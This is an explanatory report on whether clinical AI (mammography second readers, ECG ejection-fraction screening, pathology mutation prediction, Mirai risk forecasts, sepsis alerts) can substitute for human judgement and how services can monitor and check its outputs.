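1. A screening programme acts on a second reader's decisions without asking her to explain each one.
2. An AI with a comparable record does the same job as a second reader.
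3. So the programme may treat the AI's decisions as it would treat hers.

Readers pass about 19 in every 20 mammograms without giving a reason. When they recall someone, however, readers in England have to record a reason, and Google's AI does not supply one. The NHS would therefore have to change its records system before using the AI as a reader, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

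Some AI systems have a record comparable to a human reader's. Kelly and colleagues tested Google's AI on old mammograms from 115,973 women at five British services. It flagged 54.1% of the cancers that doctors diagnosed within 39 months, while the first human reader had flagged 43.7%. Its specificity was slightly lower (94.3% compared with 95.2%). In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, researchers set another AI to the first reader's specificity and found that its sensitivity was almost the same as the reader's (68.3% compared with 68.6%).

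An AI does not do the same job as a second reader, because a second reader does more than achieve a certain accuracy. The comparison does hold in two respects. A screening service can judge an AI by its results over thousands of women, as it judges its readers, and an assessment clinic can gather new evidence after a recall, whether a reader or an AI prompted it.

### Whether the AI misses the same cancers as the reader

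A second reader is useful because she finds cancers that the first reader misses. Suppose the two readers miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of all cancers, and *r* is the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

*m*₁*m*₂ + *r*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

The first term is the share of cancers both readers would miss if their misses were unrelated to each other. The second term, the covariance, is the extra share both miss because they find the same cancers difficult. If each reader misses 20%, the first term is 4% and the second is *r* times 16%.

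| Correlation of misses (*r*) | Cancers both miss, per 100 | Cancers the second reader adds, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 |

Both readers have the same accuracy in every row, so a service that knows only its AI's accuracy can't tell how many extra cancers the AI will find.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide the counts needed to estimate *r* in *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*. They ran a commercial AI on the mammograms of 454 South Korean women who had had cancer in one breast and later developed it in the other.

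| | Radiologist found it | Radiologist missed it |
|---|---|---|
| AI found it | 205 | 66 |
| AI missed it | 38 | 145 |

The radiologists missed 46.5% of the cancers and the AI missed 40.3%. If their misses were unrelated, they would have had about 85 missed cancers in common. They had 145 in common, which gives a correlation (*r*) of about 0.54 between their misses.

That figure may reflect the limits of mammograms more than those of the readers. Doctors found many of these cancers with ultrasound or MRI, and some probably did not show on the mammogram. If 133 of the 145 were invisible to any reader, the misses among the remaining cancers would be unrelated. Nobody knows how many were invisible. These women were also having follow-up after cancer, and most had dense breasts, so *r* could be quite different in ordinary screening.

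Two human readers may overlap even more. The same calculation gives an *r* of about 0.8 for pairs of people in the English data that Quinn and colleagues analysed. This comparison is unfair to the human pairs, though, because the data include cancers found up to three years later, many of which did not exist when the readers looked.

It is fairer to keep the same women and change only the second reader. When Kelly and colleagues simulated this, a person and the AI flagged 231 cancers that two people had missed, and missed 40 that two people had flagged. The AI also recalled more women than the first reader, which explains some of the gain. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since a Danish study, *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, found that an AI detected different cancers from the first reader even when the two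 were equally accurate. In another, *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, the more sensitive of two settings found as many cancers as the first reader overall, with 100 more interval cancers and 100 fewer screen-detected ones. (The second number is biased against the AI, because screen-detected cancers are the ones that human readers found.)

An AI may therefore be a more independent second reader than another person would be. The comparison fails here in the AI's favour.

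The two readers are unlikely to be completely independent, though. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a paper on monitoring industrial machinery, cites experiments in which separately written programs failed on the same hard inputs far more often than expected by chance. In the paper's own data, 21.0% of alarms were correct when two detectors agreed, compared with 40.0% for the better detector alone, because bursts of noise and corrupted recordings set off both. Screening data show nothing so extreme, and women flagged by both a radiologist and an AI have a fairly high chance of cancer. Still, agreement is weak evidence if the same flaw in the image can mislead both readers.

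The Norwegian study found weak evidence that the AI and radiologists have difficulty with the same cancers. Of the 69 screen-detected cancers that the AI had not given its top score, 21 (30.4%) had been caught by only one of the two radiologists, compared with 23.0% of screen-detected cancers in the larger Norwegian study described earlier. Both radiologists had caught the other 48.

Knowing what kind of cancer an AI tends to miss would help readers. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 cancers that an AI had missed with 11 that human readers had missed. The median size was 9 mm for the AI's misses and 21 mm for the human misses. That suggests looking hardest for small cancers, but 26 cases are too few to base a reading strategy on. *Comparing Prognostic Factors of Cancers Identified by Artificial Intelligence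 (AI)*, a much larger study, found that cancers detected by an AI were similar in size to those detected by people.

Radiologists' and AI's false alarms seem to overlap less than their misses. Hall (2025), in *What a DBT Screening Study Reveals About False Positives with AI*, reports a study by Shahrvini and colleagues of 3,183 tomosynthesis examinations. Radiologists and an AI, working separately, each raised a false alarm in about 10% of them. Both raised one in 71 examinations, compared with about 30 expected by chance, which makes *r* roughly 0.15. They marked at least one finding in common in only 46 of those 71. Many of the AI's false marks were on harmless calcium, whereas the radiologists' were most often on apparent masses.

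This low overlap is useful if the service arbitrates disagreements, because most of the false alarms will be among them. If the service had instead recalled everyone whom either reader flagged, needless recalls in this study would have risen from about 10% to 17% of examinations.

Asking readers to spend longer on each mammogram does little to prevent misses that come from the image itself. A screening service can learn how big the problem is by filling in the Korean table with data on its own cancers, including interval cancers, because counting only cancers found at screening leaves out almost every case that both readers missed.

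### Asking a colleague for reasons

A colleague who has to explain why he wants a recall may point out a distortion the first reader overlooked, or realise he was looking at an old scar and change his mind, but an AI that returns only a box and a score can do neither.

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, argue that an AI cannot simply replace a human second opinion, because it cannot offer reasons or respond to the doctor's. Doctors treat a second opinion as the judgement of a peer, someone equally qualified who has considered the same evidence with the same care. When a peer disagrees, the doctor in charge should become less confident, and she must justify going against the peer's view. The two can usually settle the matter by exchanging reasons, or at least find out what further evidence they need. When an AI disagrees, she must either adopt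 a diagnosis she can't confirm or reject it without being able to explain what was wrong with it, so the burden of proof falls entirely on her.

Kempt and Nagel do not think that current explanation tools remove the problem, because the doctor still has to supply the medical reasoning herself.

They propose a "rule of disagreement". If an AI contradicts the doctor's initial diagnosis, a second doctor has to give an opinion. If the AI agrees, nobody needs to do anything more. To support the rule, they imagine a trusted colleague who gives a contrary diagnosis and dies before he can explain it. They argue that the doctor in charge may not simply adopt that diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it.

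That seems right, but it would be just as wrong for her to ignore him. If he was usually right, his opinion is a good reason to look again or ask somebody else. An AI's flag can be a reason in the same way. The example therefore supports checking after a disagreement and shows that an opinion can be evidence even when nobody can explain it.

Kempt and Nagel attribute to Braun and colleagues the objection that a second opinion is only ever additional evidence. They argue that doctors always have to weigh uncertain information, so an AI's output doesn't change the burden of proof. Kempt and Nagel reply that medicine treats human second opinions as more than evidence. Their reply is weaker for breast screening, where arbitrators who receive an unexplained flag may lack only a short written reason. Losing that reason matters less than losing a conversation, but it still matters when the AI has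 marked healthy tissue.

Clinicians and patients also disagree about what to compare AI to. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, clinicians variously compared it to a more expert colleague, a peer and a less expert one. A patient interviewed for *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death* said that the AI's advice was just data, like the readings from a heart monitor, and not a second opinion.

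Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object to the other half of the rule, which lets the doctor stop when the AI agrees with her. Two doctors can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, or by coincidence, and they find this out only by comparing their reasons. A doctor can't compare reasons with an AI that gives none, so its agreement needs as much justification as its disagreement. Jongsma and Sand argue that if the rule is sound, it should require a second doctor in both cases. The AI would then save no work, which they see as a possible reason to reject the rule.

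Agreement can mislead, as the joint-miss calculation shows, but that doesn't mean every agreement needs the same check as a disagreement. Among the English women, cancer was six times as common in those the two readers disagreed about as in those both had passed. A service that has measured how often its readers and its AI miss the same cancers can also justify relying on their agreement for thousands of women at once. A disagreement is about a particular spot in one woman's breast, so someone has to look at it.

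Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, doubt that the idea of a peer applies to AI, and question whether every disagreement must be settled in favor of one side. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung and a history of intestinal bleeding. An AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, based on what happened to similar patients. The doctor, who has heard that the patient is afraid of bleeding, would rather monitor the clot. Consulting a second doctor would take time and might add to the disagreement by producing a third suggested treatment. The first doctor might do better to partially adjust her plan in response to the output, for example by prescribing a shorter course of blood thinners.

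These objections matter most when doctors have to choose a treatment quickly. The rule of disagreement suits a screening service fairly well, because the service already has arbitration in place and a short delay does little harm. The service can also still compromise, for example with the earlier follow-up described in the previous section.

Many doctors would follow something like the rule anyway. In *Medical Expectations of Physicians on AI Solutions in Daily Practice*, 53% of physicians said they would ask for a third opinion if they disagreed with an equally accurate AI. If the AI were more accurate than physicians, 68% said they would ask for one, and only 11% said they would side with the AI.

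The rule also assumes that the doctor has formed an opinion before she sees the output. Kempt and Nagel acknowledge in a short summary of their argument, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), that a doctor might look at the AI's diagnosis first and then make hers match. They suggest software that responds only after she has entered a diagnosis, and an appeal to professional ethics. The software is more dependable, but in the experiments described earlier, people who had already committed to a correct answer still sometimes gave it up.

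When the reader disagrees with the AI, she can't discuss the case with it, so she has to either look for a finding that would have persuaded her if a colleague had pointed it out, or ask a colleague to look at the case without telling him her conclusion.

### One fault at every site

A tired reader may miss a cancer that she would have caught in the morning. Software does not get tired, and *Dual-modality CAD for breast cancer screening* describes this as a long-standing source of hope, because decades of effort have hardly reduced the variability of human readers.

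But the variation between people also limits the damage one of them can do. Suppose 20 readers share a service's second reads equally, and each misses 20% of cancers. If one of them misses 40% one month, the overall miss rate for that month rises to 21%. If a faulty update has the same effect on an AI that does all the second reads, the rate rises to 40%, and the same thing happens at every other service that installed the update.

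A new scanner can have a similar effect with no change to the software. Kelly and colleagues saw this when they connected Google's AI to two London services with 12 screening sites. It processed 9,266 cases without affecting any woman's care. The researchers had chosen its thresholds using mammograms from around 2016, but the deployment began in late 2023. After about two weeks, the AI was flagging far more women than they had intended, so they raised the thresholds.

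| | AI flagged, original threshold | First reader recalled | AI flagged, new threshold | First reader recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The researchers had aimed for the AI to flag at most two percentage points more women than the first reader recalled. The new threshold achieved this at the first service but not at the second.

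Such a change in the data a system receives is called distribution shift. The scanners were probably one cause. In the older mammograms, the AI had flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. The mix of cases had changed too, and human readers had become more selective. The AI could still tell cancers from healthy breasts about as well as before, with an area under the curve of 0.98 in both the old and the new data. This is the chance that a randomly chosen breast with cancer scores higher than one without. The scores had shifted relative to the threshold, so moving the threshold largely corrected the problem at one of the services.

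Human readers can also share a fault, since they may have the same training and look at images from the same bad scanner. But a person can often adapt to images that look slightly different, whereas someone had to notice the AI's problem and change a setting to fix it.

This fault was easy to notice because it produced too many flags. A fault that made the AI miss cancers would be harder to notice, since a missed cancer looks like any other normal result. The researchers used the recall rate in place of accuracy because they did not yet know which women had cancer. A stable recall rate is only partly reassuring, because an AI could flag the usual number of women but choose the wrong ones.

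Measuring sensitivity directly takes longer. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring it to within five percentage points requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers. The two services together found 73 cancers in roughly two months of screening, so at that rate they would need about four to six months, during which a faulty update could affect many women.

Shared faults require monitoring the system, which more care from individual readers can't replace. A service could test each new version on local mammograms with known outcomes before using it, and compare the share of women flagged on each scanner every week. Kelly and colleagues saw large swings from week to week, so the service would also need to decide in advance how big a change should trigger an investigation.

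It also needs people who can take over, because even an AI that is working normally can't read everything. Another Danish study, *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, had to exclude 13,923 of 272,008 mammograms (about 5%) because the AI didn't support the image type. A service that had let its second readers go would have nobody to read these mammograms, or to take over if it had to switch the software off.

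### A disagreement that depends on a setting

Human readers also differ in how readily they recall women, but a service can't set their thresholds directly, as it can with an AI. The choice of threshold has a large effect. In the systematic review *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, the pooled false positive rate for Transpara was 71.8% when it flagged scores above 3 and 10.8% when it flagged scores above 9, while the proportion of false negatives rose from 0.02% to 0.12%. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, an AI recalled 48.3% more women than the first reader at one setting and about the same number at another.

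The AI's threshold therefore determines how often it and a reader disagree. At the first London service, the AI originally flagged 11.3% of women and the first reader recalled 3.8%, so they must have disagreed about at least 7.5%, even if the AI flagged everyone the reader recalled. Under the rule of disagreement, all of those women would have needed a second doctor. When the researchers moved the threshold, the minimum fell to 2.0%, although the AI's skill had not changed.

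An arbitrator learns little from the fact that the AI flagged a mammogram. She should also know what share of women it flags at its current setting and where this mammogram ranks. Suppose the AI flags 12% of women and her colleagues recall 5%. If the service had set the AI to match that 5%, it would not have flagged a mammogram that ranks just inside the top 12%, so the disagreement mostly reflects the setting. If the mammogram ranks in the top 1%, the AI would have flagged it at almost any reasonable setting, and she should be slower to dismiss it. Checking this adds only a few seconds to each case if the software displays the rank.

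The scores from Google's AI, like Transpara's, are not probabilities of cancer, and Kelly and colleagues suggest adding another model to correct them. Until a vendor does this, a service can use its own records to calculate how often women in each score range turned out to have cancer.

Choosing a threshold also means judging how many healthy women a service is willing to recall to find one more cancer. Kelly and colleagues chose to favour sensitivity, within what each site could handle. A service should make that decision before it sees individual cases. Kempt and Nagel warn that a doctor who could adjust an AI's parameters would be tempted to keep adjusting them until it gave the answer she expected. A service could do much the same by raising the threshold whenever its arbitrators grew tired of the flags. Lack of staff can be a legitimate reason to raise the threshold, but the service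 should then estimate how many more cancers will go unflagged and monitor the result.

### Answering for mistakes and learning from them

When a human reader misses an obvious cancer, her service can show her the mammogram, and she may read differently the next day. If she keeps making such mistakes, the service can retrain her or stop her reading, and her regulator can restrict her right to practise. She knows this while she works. An AI has no licence to lose, so these pressures have to act on the people who make, buy and use it.

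When the AI misses a cancer, the vendor can retrain the model but usually does not know what happened to each woman afterwards, while the hospital can find out but can change only the model's threshold. Unless the hospital sends back its missed cases and the vendor uses them, the same version will go on making the same mistake. A hospital could write both steps into the purchase contract, along with notice of every update.

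One advantage of AI is that a better version of the software can improve every site at once, whereas when a human reader learns from a missed cancer, her colleagues at other hospitals usually don't. But a retrained model may also do worse on cases that the old one got right, so clinicians need evidence about each new version, beyond the old version's record, to decide how far to rely on it.

Auditing the AI and the human readers is hard for a hospital because its records may be incomplete. Kelly and colleagues found that local databases could be missing interval cancers, and had to add known cases to match the rates in a national system. An audit based on incomplete records would make both the AI and the human readers look better than they are.

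Patients seem to expect several parties to answer for mistakes. In *Patient perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence in prostate cancer diagnosis*, 76% of respondents would hold the hospital accountable for a misdiagnosis, 70% the radiologist and 55% the program's developer. Most (79%) were happy for a computer to check a radiologist's diagnosis, and 91% wanted a radiologist to check a computer's. Only 15% would accept an AI as the sole decision-maker, even if it was highly certain.

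The AI's lack of accountability is a reason to monitor the system and name who is responsible for that. This lack does not by itself mean that a reader should spend longer on each mammogram, because she cannot take on the vendor's responsibility by looking harder. Her role is to report the errors she finds, including marks in the wrong place when the overall result is correct.

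## Checking outputs that a second look cannot confirm

An arbitrator who doubts an AI's mark on a mammogram can look at the tissue again and may recognise an old scar. Other AI systems report things that no clinician can see in the input. Software can infer from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, that the heart is pumping weakly. A cardiologist who rereads the ECG will probably see nothing unusual whether the software is right or wrong, so she learns almost nothing about whether to trust the result.

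She needs a confirmatory test, which looks for the same problem in a different way, as a biopsy does after a suspicious mammogram.

### A weak heart on an ordinary ECG

The ejection fraction is the share of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that each beat pumps out. A low fraction often causes no symptoms at first, and early treatment can delay heart failure. Clinicians confirm a low fraction with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart that usually takes less than an hour. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, Thao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) put the cost of an echocardiogram at $1,801 and assumed that an AI reading adds $50 to the cost of an ordinary ECG.

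The data came from EAGLE, an American trial that randomised 120 primary care teams. According to *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021), 22,641 adults without known heart failure had an ECG as part of usual care, and only the teams in one group could see the AI's result. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* describes how a positive result triggered an email suggesting an echocardiogram, followed by more emails if the clinician neither ordered one nor gave a reason. Negative results went into the patient's record without an email.

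Within 90 days, clinicians newly diagnosed an ejection fraction of 50% or less in 2.1% of patients in the AI group and 1.6% in the control group. They ordered about the same number of echocardiograms in both groups, but scanned a larger share of flagged patients when they knew about the flag (49.6% compared with 38.1%). *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) combined EAGLE with two other trials and estimated that AI leads to one extra diagnosis for every 204 people screened.

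Even so, half of the flagged patients in EAGLE's AI group never had the confirmatory test. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a Taiwanese trial of hospital inpatients in which doctors scanned only 231 of the 629 patients whose flags they could see. Missing scans can also make the software look worse than it is. Ahmed and colleagues give EAGLE a positive predictive value of about 19.5%, which is the share of all flagged patients who received a diagnosis. Among flagged patients who had a scan, the share was about 39%.

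More diagnoses do not necessarily make patients healthier. Deaths in the Taiwanese trial were about as common with the AI as without it, and *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* notes that neither trial was designed to show a benefit to patients.

### A tumour's molecular type on a stained slide

Pathologists classify many tumours by staining a thin slice and examining the cells under a microscope. Treatment also increasingly depends on mutations, which are mostly invisible on a stained slide, according to *What practicing pathologists and oncologists should know*.

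*Hetairos is a histology-based artificial intelligence model* (Jin, Shmatko and colleagues, 2026) describes software trained to sort tumours of the brain and spinal cord into 102 molecular types. Five specialist pathologists who judged 210 slides chose the right type 30% of the time on average, compared with 68% for the software. When a pathologist and the software disagree about a slide like these, the software is therefore more often right, so her disagreement is weak evidence that its output is wrong. Rare tumours may be an exception, because the pathologists did about as well on them as the software did.

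A laboratory can check the software's result with DNA methylation profiling, which reads chemical marks on the tumour's DNA. Profiling costs about €400 per case, compared with €1 to €2 for the software. In Heidelberg, Jin and colleagues ran the software on 210 new cases without showing pathologists the results. The software took 12 minutes per slide, while a full diagnosis with molecular tests took about 16 days. It was right in 120 of the 133 cases where it gave one tumour type a probability above 50%, but in only 35 of the other 77. A laboratory could use these probabilities to decide which tests to run first, but relying on the results above 50% alone would have meant 13 wrong diagnoses.

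Confirmatory tests can also use up tissue. Doctors test lung cancers for mutations in the EGFR gene because certain drugs target tumours that have them. At Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, a rapid test gives results in about 49 hours and full sequencing in 18 days, but the rapid test can leave too little tissue from a small biopsy for sequencing.

Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, tested a model at the hospital that takes 44 minutes to estimate the chance of an EGFR mutation from a stained slide. They ran it on 197 samples without affecting anyone's care. If the hospital had accepted very high and very low scores and used the rapid test only for the rest, it could have skipped 18% to 43% of rapid tests, depending on the thresholds. With the thresholds that skipped the most tests, 96.3% of negative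 results would have been correct, about the same as the rapid test's past rate of 95.4%. Sequencing would still have to confirm positive results, because the choice of drug depends on the exact mutation.

Replacing sequencing as well would be much riskier. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* warns that published results do not establish a safe threshold for withholding molecular tests, since a missed mutation could deny a patient an effective drug. But even when a test exists, its results may come too late. *Precision oncology at speed* reports a median of 64 days at one centre in 2017, compared with a guideline target of 10 days for lung cancer results.

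Laboratory tests can also be wrong. In *H&E-based MSI/MMR testing with AI in colorectal cancer*, Bass, Ntelemis and colleagues (2025) compared software with standard tests for a DNA repair fault that makes bowel cancers more likely to respond to immunotherapy. The software returned "indeterminate" for 13.5% of 3,576 slides and agreed with the standard tests on 93.8% of the others. Bass and colleagues cite a specificity of only 79% to 83% for the standard tests, so some of the disagreements may be errors in those tests.

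### The risk of a future breast cancer

A forecast is harder to check because there may be no cancer to find yet. The risk model Mirai can rate a woman as high risk even when her mammogram looks normal. Suppose it gives each of 100 women a 6% risk for the next year. If six of them develop cancer in that year, the forecast is accurate for the group, even though the other 94 stay healthy. One woman's outcome cannot show whether 6% was the right figure for her.

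In *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*, Chung, Davis and colleagues (2026) used Mirai at a San Francisco public hospital where most patients are poor. Mirai flagged 525 of 4,145 women as at high risk of breast cancer over the next year. On one or two days a week, staff offered flagged women an immediate reading of their mammogram and, if it looked abnormal, further imaging the same day. The radiologists knew that Mirai had flagged these women, but did not see their scores or any marks on the images.

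Only 100 women accepted this offer. They were self-selected, but the schedule excluded far more women than declining did. Of the women flagged, 410 came on days when the hospital was not making the offer. Of the other 115, eight declined, two were ineligible, and staff could not reach five in time.

Radiologists recalled 31 of the 100 women, and six turned out to have cancer. The median time from mammogram to the end of further imaging was 1.3 hours, compared with about 36 days for flagged women on the other days. The median time to biopsy fell from 59 days to 20. Chung and colleagues do not give a cost per woman, but the radiologists said they needed no extra staff. The hospital arranged about 17 immediate readings for each woman with cancer whose care it sped up.

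The rate of six cancers in 100 women may make Mirai look better than it is. Doctors found ten cancers among the 410 flagged women who had ordinary care, or 2.4 per 100, and the difference could be due to chance. Radiologists also recalled a larger share of the same-day group (31.0% compared with 21.5%). They may have been more willing to recall a woman when they knew about the flag and she was still in the building, so their reading was not an independent check.

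Same-day care also tested only whether a woman had a detectable cancer that day. Radiologists read 69 of the 100 mammograms as normal, and those women had no further tests, although Mirai had rated them at high risk for the coming year. The researchers guaranteed only three months of follow-up. UCSF Radiology says it is offering MRI scans to women its AI model rates as "very high risk". MRI can find some cancers that a mammogram does not show, but a clear scan would not prove the forecast wrong either. To check a one-year forecast fully, the hospital has to wait a year and count the cancers among all the women with similar scores.

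### Negative results that nobody tests

As in screening, a positive result can lead to a confirmatory test, but clinicians usually don't investigate further after a negative one. Thao and colleagues give the figures for EAGLE's AI group, defining a low ejection fraction as 40% or less.

| AI result | Patients | Had an echocardiogram | Low ejection fraction found | Never scanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
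| Positive | 692 | 343 | 78 | 349 |
| Negative | 10,881 | 1,879 | 24 | 9,002 |

The AI seems to have caught 78 of 102 cases of low ejection fraction, a sensitivity of 76%. But if the condition was as common among unscanned patients as among scanned patients with the same AI result, there were about 79 more cases among the patients the AI flagged and 115 among those it didn't. The AI would then have caught about 157 of 296 cases, a sensitivity of 53%.

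Clinicians chose whom to scan and probably picked patients who seemed more likely to have heart trouble, so the true rate among the unscanned negatives may be lower than 1.3%. The next table shows how much the AI's sensitivity changes with that rate if the estimate for the unscanned positives stays the same. The second row uses the rate among scanned negatives in the control group, whose clinicians did not see the AI's results.

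| Low ejection fraction among unscanned negatives | Hidden cases | AI's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 115 | 53% |
| 0.8% | 71 | 62% |
| 0.3% | 27 | 76% |
| None | 0 | 87% |

The trial's records cannot show which row is closest to the truth, even though 1,879 patients with negative results had a scan. Fewer scans could show this if the researchers chose the patients at random. If they scanned 1,000 of the 9,002 patients this way, they would expect to find about 13 cases if the rate was 1.3% and three if it was 0.3%. Multiplying the count by nine would give a rough estimate of the hidden cases in the whole group.

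These scans would cost about $1.8 million, so a service has to choose its sample size carefully. They would also find few patients to treat. Clinicians in the AI group found one case for every four or five scans of flagged patients and one for every 78 scans of the others. This difference is a good reason to scan flagged patients first, but it also explains how a service can go for years without learning what its software misses.

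A London study avoided the problem because everyone in it had both the AI-analysed ECG and an echocardiogram. In *Artificial intelligence analysis of the single-lead ECG predicts long-term clinical outcomes*, Alrumayh, Bächtiger and colleagues (2025) followed 1,007 patients who were already attending for an echocardiogram. The AI flagged 84 of the 99 patients with an ejection fraction of 40% or less and missed the other 15. If the hospitals had scanned only the flagged patients, they would have found the 84 and had no evidence that the AI had missed anyone.

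The same study suggests that a false positive can still be informative. Among patients whose ejection fraction was 50% or more, 27.2% of those the AI had flagged died or had a serious cardiovascular event within two years, compared with 11.9% of those it had not flagged. The flagged patients still had about 1.7 times the risk after the researchers adjusted for age and other illnesses. So an echocardiogram that ruled out a weak heart did not show that the patient was well.

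To check an AI that reads slides, a laboratory can run the molecular test on stored tissue from a random sample of the negatives. A breast screening programme can link Mirai's scores to later cancer diagnoses, which eventually tests every forecast. Until then, the San Francisco hospital had some protection because radiologists read every mammogram, whatever its score. They found eight of the 25 cancers in women whom Mirai had not flagged. Screening low-scoring women less often would weaken this protection, and *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* cautions against taking that step lightly while evidence on fast-growing cancers is still immature.

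### Sepsis and deterioration alerts

Some hospital software warns that an inpatient may deteriorate within hours or may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. No test can show in time whether these alerts are correct. Sepsis has no single definitive test. A blood culture, which shows whether bacteria grow from a blood sample, often takes a day or more and can be negative in a patient who has sepsis.

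A clinician who goes to the bedside can tell whether the patient is already deteriorating. She can check his blood pressure, breathing and alertness, look for a source of infection, and order a quick blood test for signs that his organs are short of oxygen. She may find a harmless cause for the alert, such as a loose sensor. But she cannot tell whether a patient who looks well now will still be well in six hours, and an early warning is most useful while the patient still looks well. A normal examination is therefore a reason to gather new evidence by repeating the observations soon, rather than to dismiss the alert.

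Acting on an alert can make it look false. Suppose the software flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would deteriorate without extra care. If staff respond to every alert and prevent half of these cases, an audit will find that only 15 of the 100 patients deteriorated. A hospital that ignored the alerts would count 30 and appear to have better software. The pneumonia model described earlier went wrong for a similar reason, since intensive care had made patients with asthma seem low-risk.

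An audit can also make a false sepsis alert look correct. The alert may prompt a doctor to prescribe antibiotics and write "suspected sepsis" in the notes, and the audit may then count either of these as confirmation.

A hospital can reduce these problems by first running the software silently, as the researchers in Heidelberg and New York did, and recording what happens to the patients it would have flagged. Usual care will still prevent some of the deteriorations it predicts, so the software may be somewhat more accurate than it appears. The hospital can then show alerts for a random half of patients and compare the two groups, as Tsai and colleagues did with their ECG alerts. This tests whether the alerts help patients, which matters more than how many alerts look correct in an audit.

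### What a clinician can still check

Even without a timely confirmatory test, a clinician can check the input for visible flaws. Campanella and colleagues describe a sample with an EGFR mutation that their model scored as more likely negative. The slide showed mostly blood and almost no tumour. A pathologist could have seen that it was a poor basis for ruling out a mutation, even though the mutation itself was not visible.

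The system may also work less well for some patients. Campanella and colleagues' model was less accurate on samples from metastases than on those from the original tumour, with areas under the curve of 0.75 and 0.90. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* describes an ECG model that was less accurate in people with pacemakers or existing heart failure. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* reports that Mirai scored 0.63 among 3,110 Mexican women, compared with 0.76 to 0.81 in American, Swedish and Taiwanese tests, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It scored 0.55 on one make of mammography machine, but that figure is very uncertain because only 76 of the women developed cancer.

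Comparing an AI result with the clinical picture is more useful for questioning a negative result than a positive one. A patient with breathlessness and swollen ankles may need an echocardiogram even if the AI result is negative. But a lack of symptoms is a poor reason to dismiss a positive result, because the software is most useful for finding disease that has not caused symptoms yet. The clinician should also know what information the software used. Hetairos can take the patient's age and the tumour's location into account, so checking its result against them is not an independent check.

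The last check is to consider how much harm a wrong result could do before anyone can correct it. Even a doubtful flag may justify an echocardiogram, as it may justify a recall after screening. A doctor can stop antibiotics if sepsis later looks unlikely, but cannot recover the hours lost by treating it late. Cancer treatment is harder to reverse. Doctors usually wait for the EGFR result because tumours with a mutation respond better if the patient receives a targeted drug first. Campanella and colleagues suggest that hospitals without a rapid test could start chemotherapy or immunotherapy sooner when their model finds no mutation. That may be reasonable for a patient too ill to wait 18 days for sequencing, but if the model is wrong, she will have started the wrong treatment before her doctor finds out.

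## Setting the amount of checking

Harm that nobody can reverse is a reason to check more, but a service still has to decide how much more. Time that a clinician spends on one output is not available for another patient, and some checks do damage by overturning outputs that were right. A check pays when the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost, much as a court weighs a precaution against the harm it would avoid:

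*p* · *d* · *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) · *f* · *K*

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the output is wrong | 1% or 2% |
| *d* | Chance that the check catches a wrong output | 60% |
| *L* | Harm averted by catching it | 100 |
| *c* | Effort of one check | 0.5 |
| *f* | Chance that the check overturns a right output | 3% |
| *K* | Harm of overturning a right output | 10 |

*L*, *c* and *K* can be in any unit, as long as it is the same for all three. If 2% of outputs are wrong, the left side is 0.02 × 0.6 × 100 = 1.2 and the right side is 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.03 × 10 = 0.79, so the check is worth doing. If 1% are wrong, the left side falls to 0.6 and the right side stays at about 0.8, so the check is not worth doing. The two sides are equal when *p* is (*c* + *fK*) / (*dL* + *fK*), which is about 1.3%.

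| Change to the example | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|
| None | 1.3% |
| The check overturns 10% of right outputs | 2.5% |
| The check takes three times the effort | 3.0% |
| The check catches 21% of wrong outputs | 3.8% |
| A wrong output does ten times the harm | 0.13% |

The 21% comes from the Korean women, among whom radiologists found 38 of the 183 cancers that an AI had missed. Many of the 183 may have been invisible on any mammogram, so other services could do better. Still, a service may be far too optimistic if it assumes its readers will catch most of the AI's misses.

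Flags and clearances need separate calculations. Among the thousand women in the earlier example, 30 of the 35 flags were false. The two harms are reversed for a flag, because accepting a wrong flag leads to a needless recall (10) and dismissing a right one misses a cancer (100). Checking a flag then has a benefit of about 5.1 and a drawback of about 0.9, so it is clearly worthwhile.

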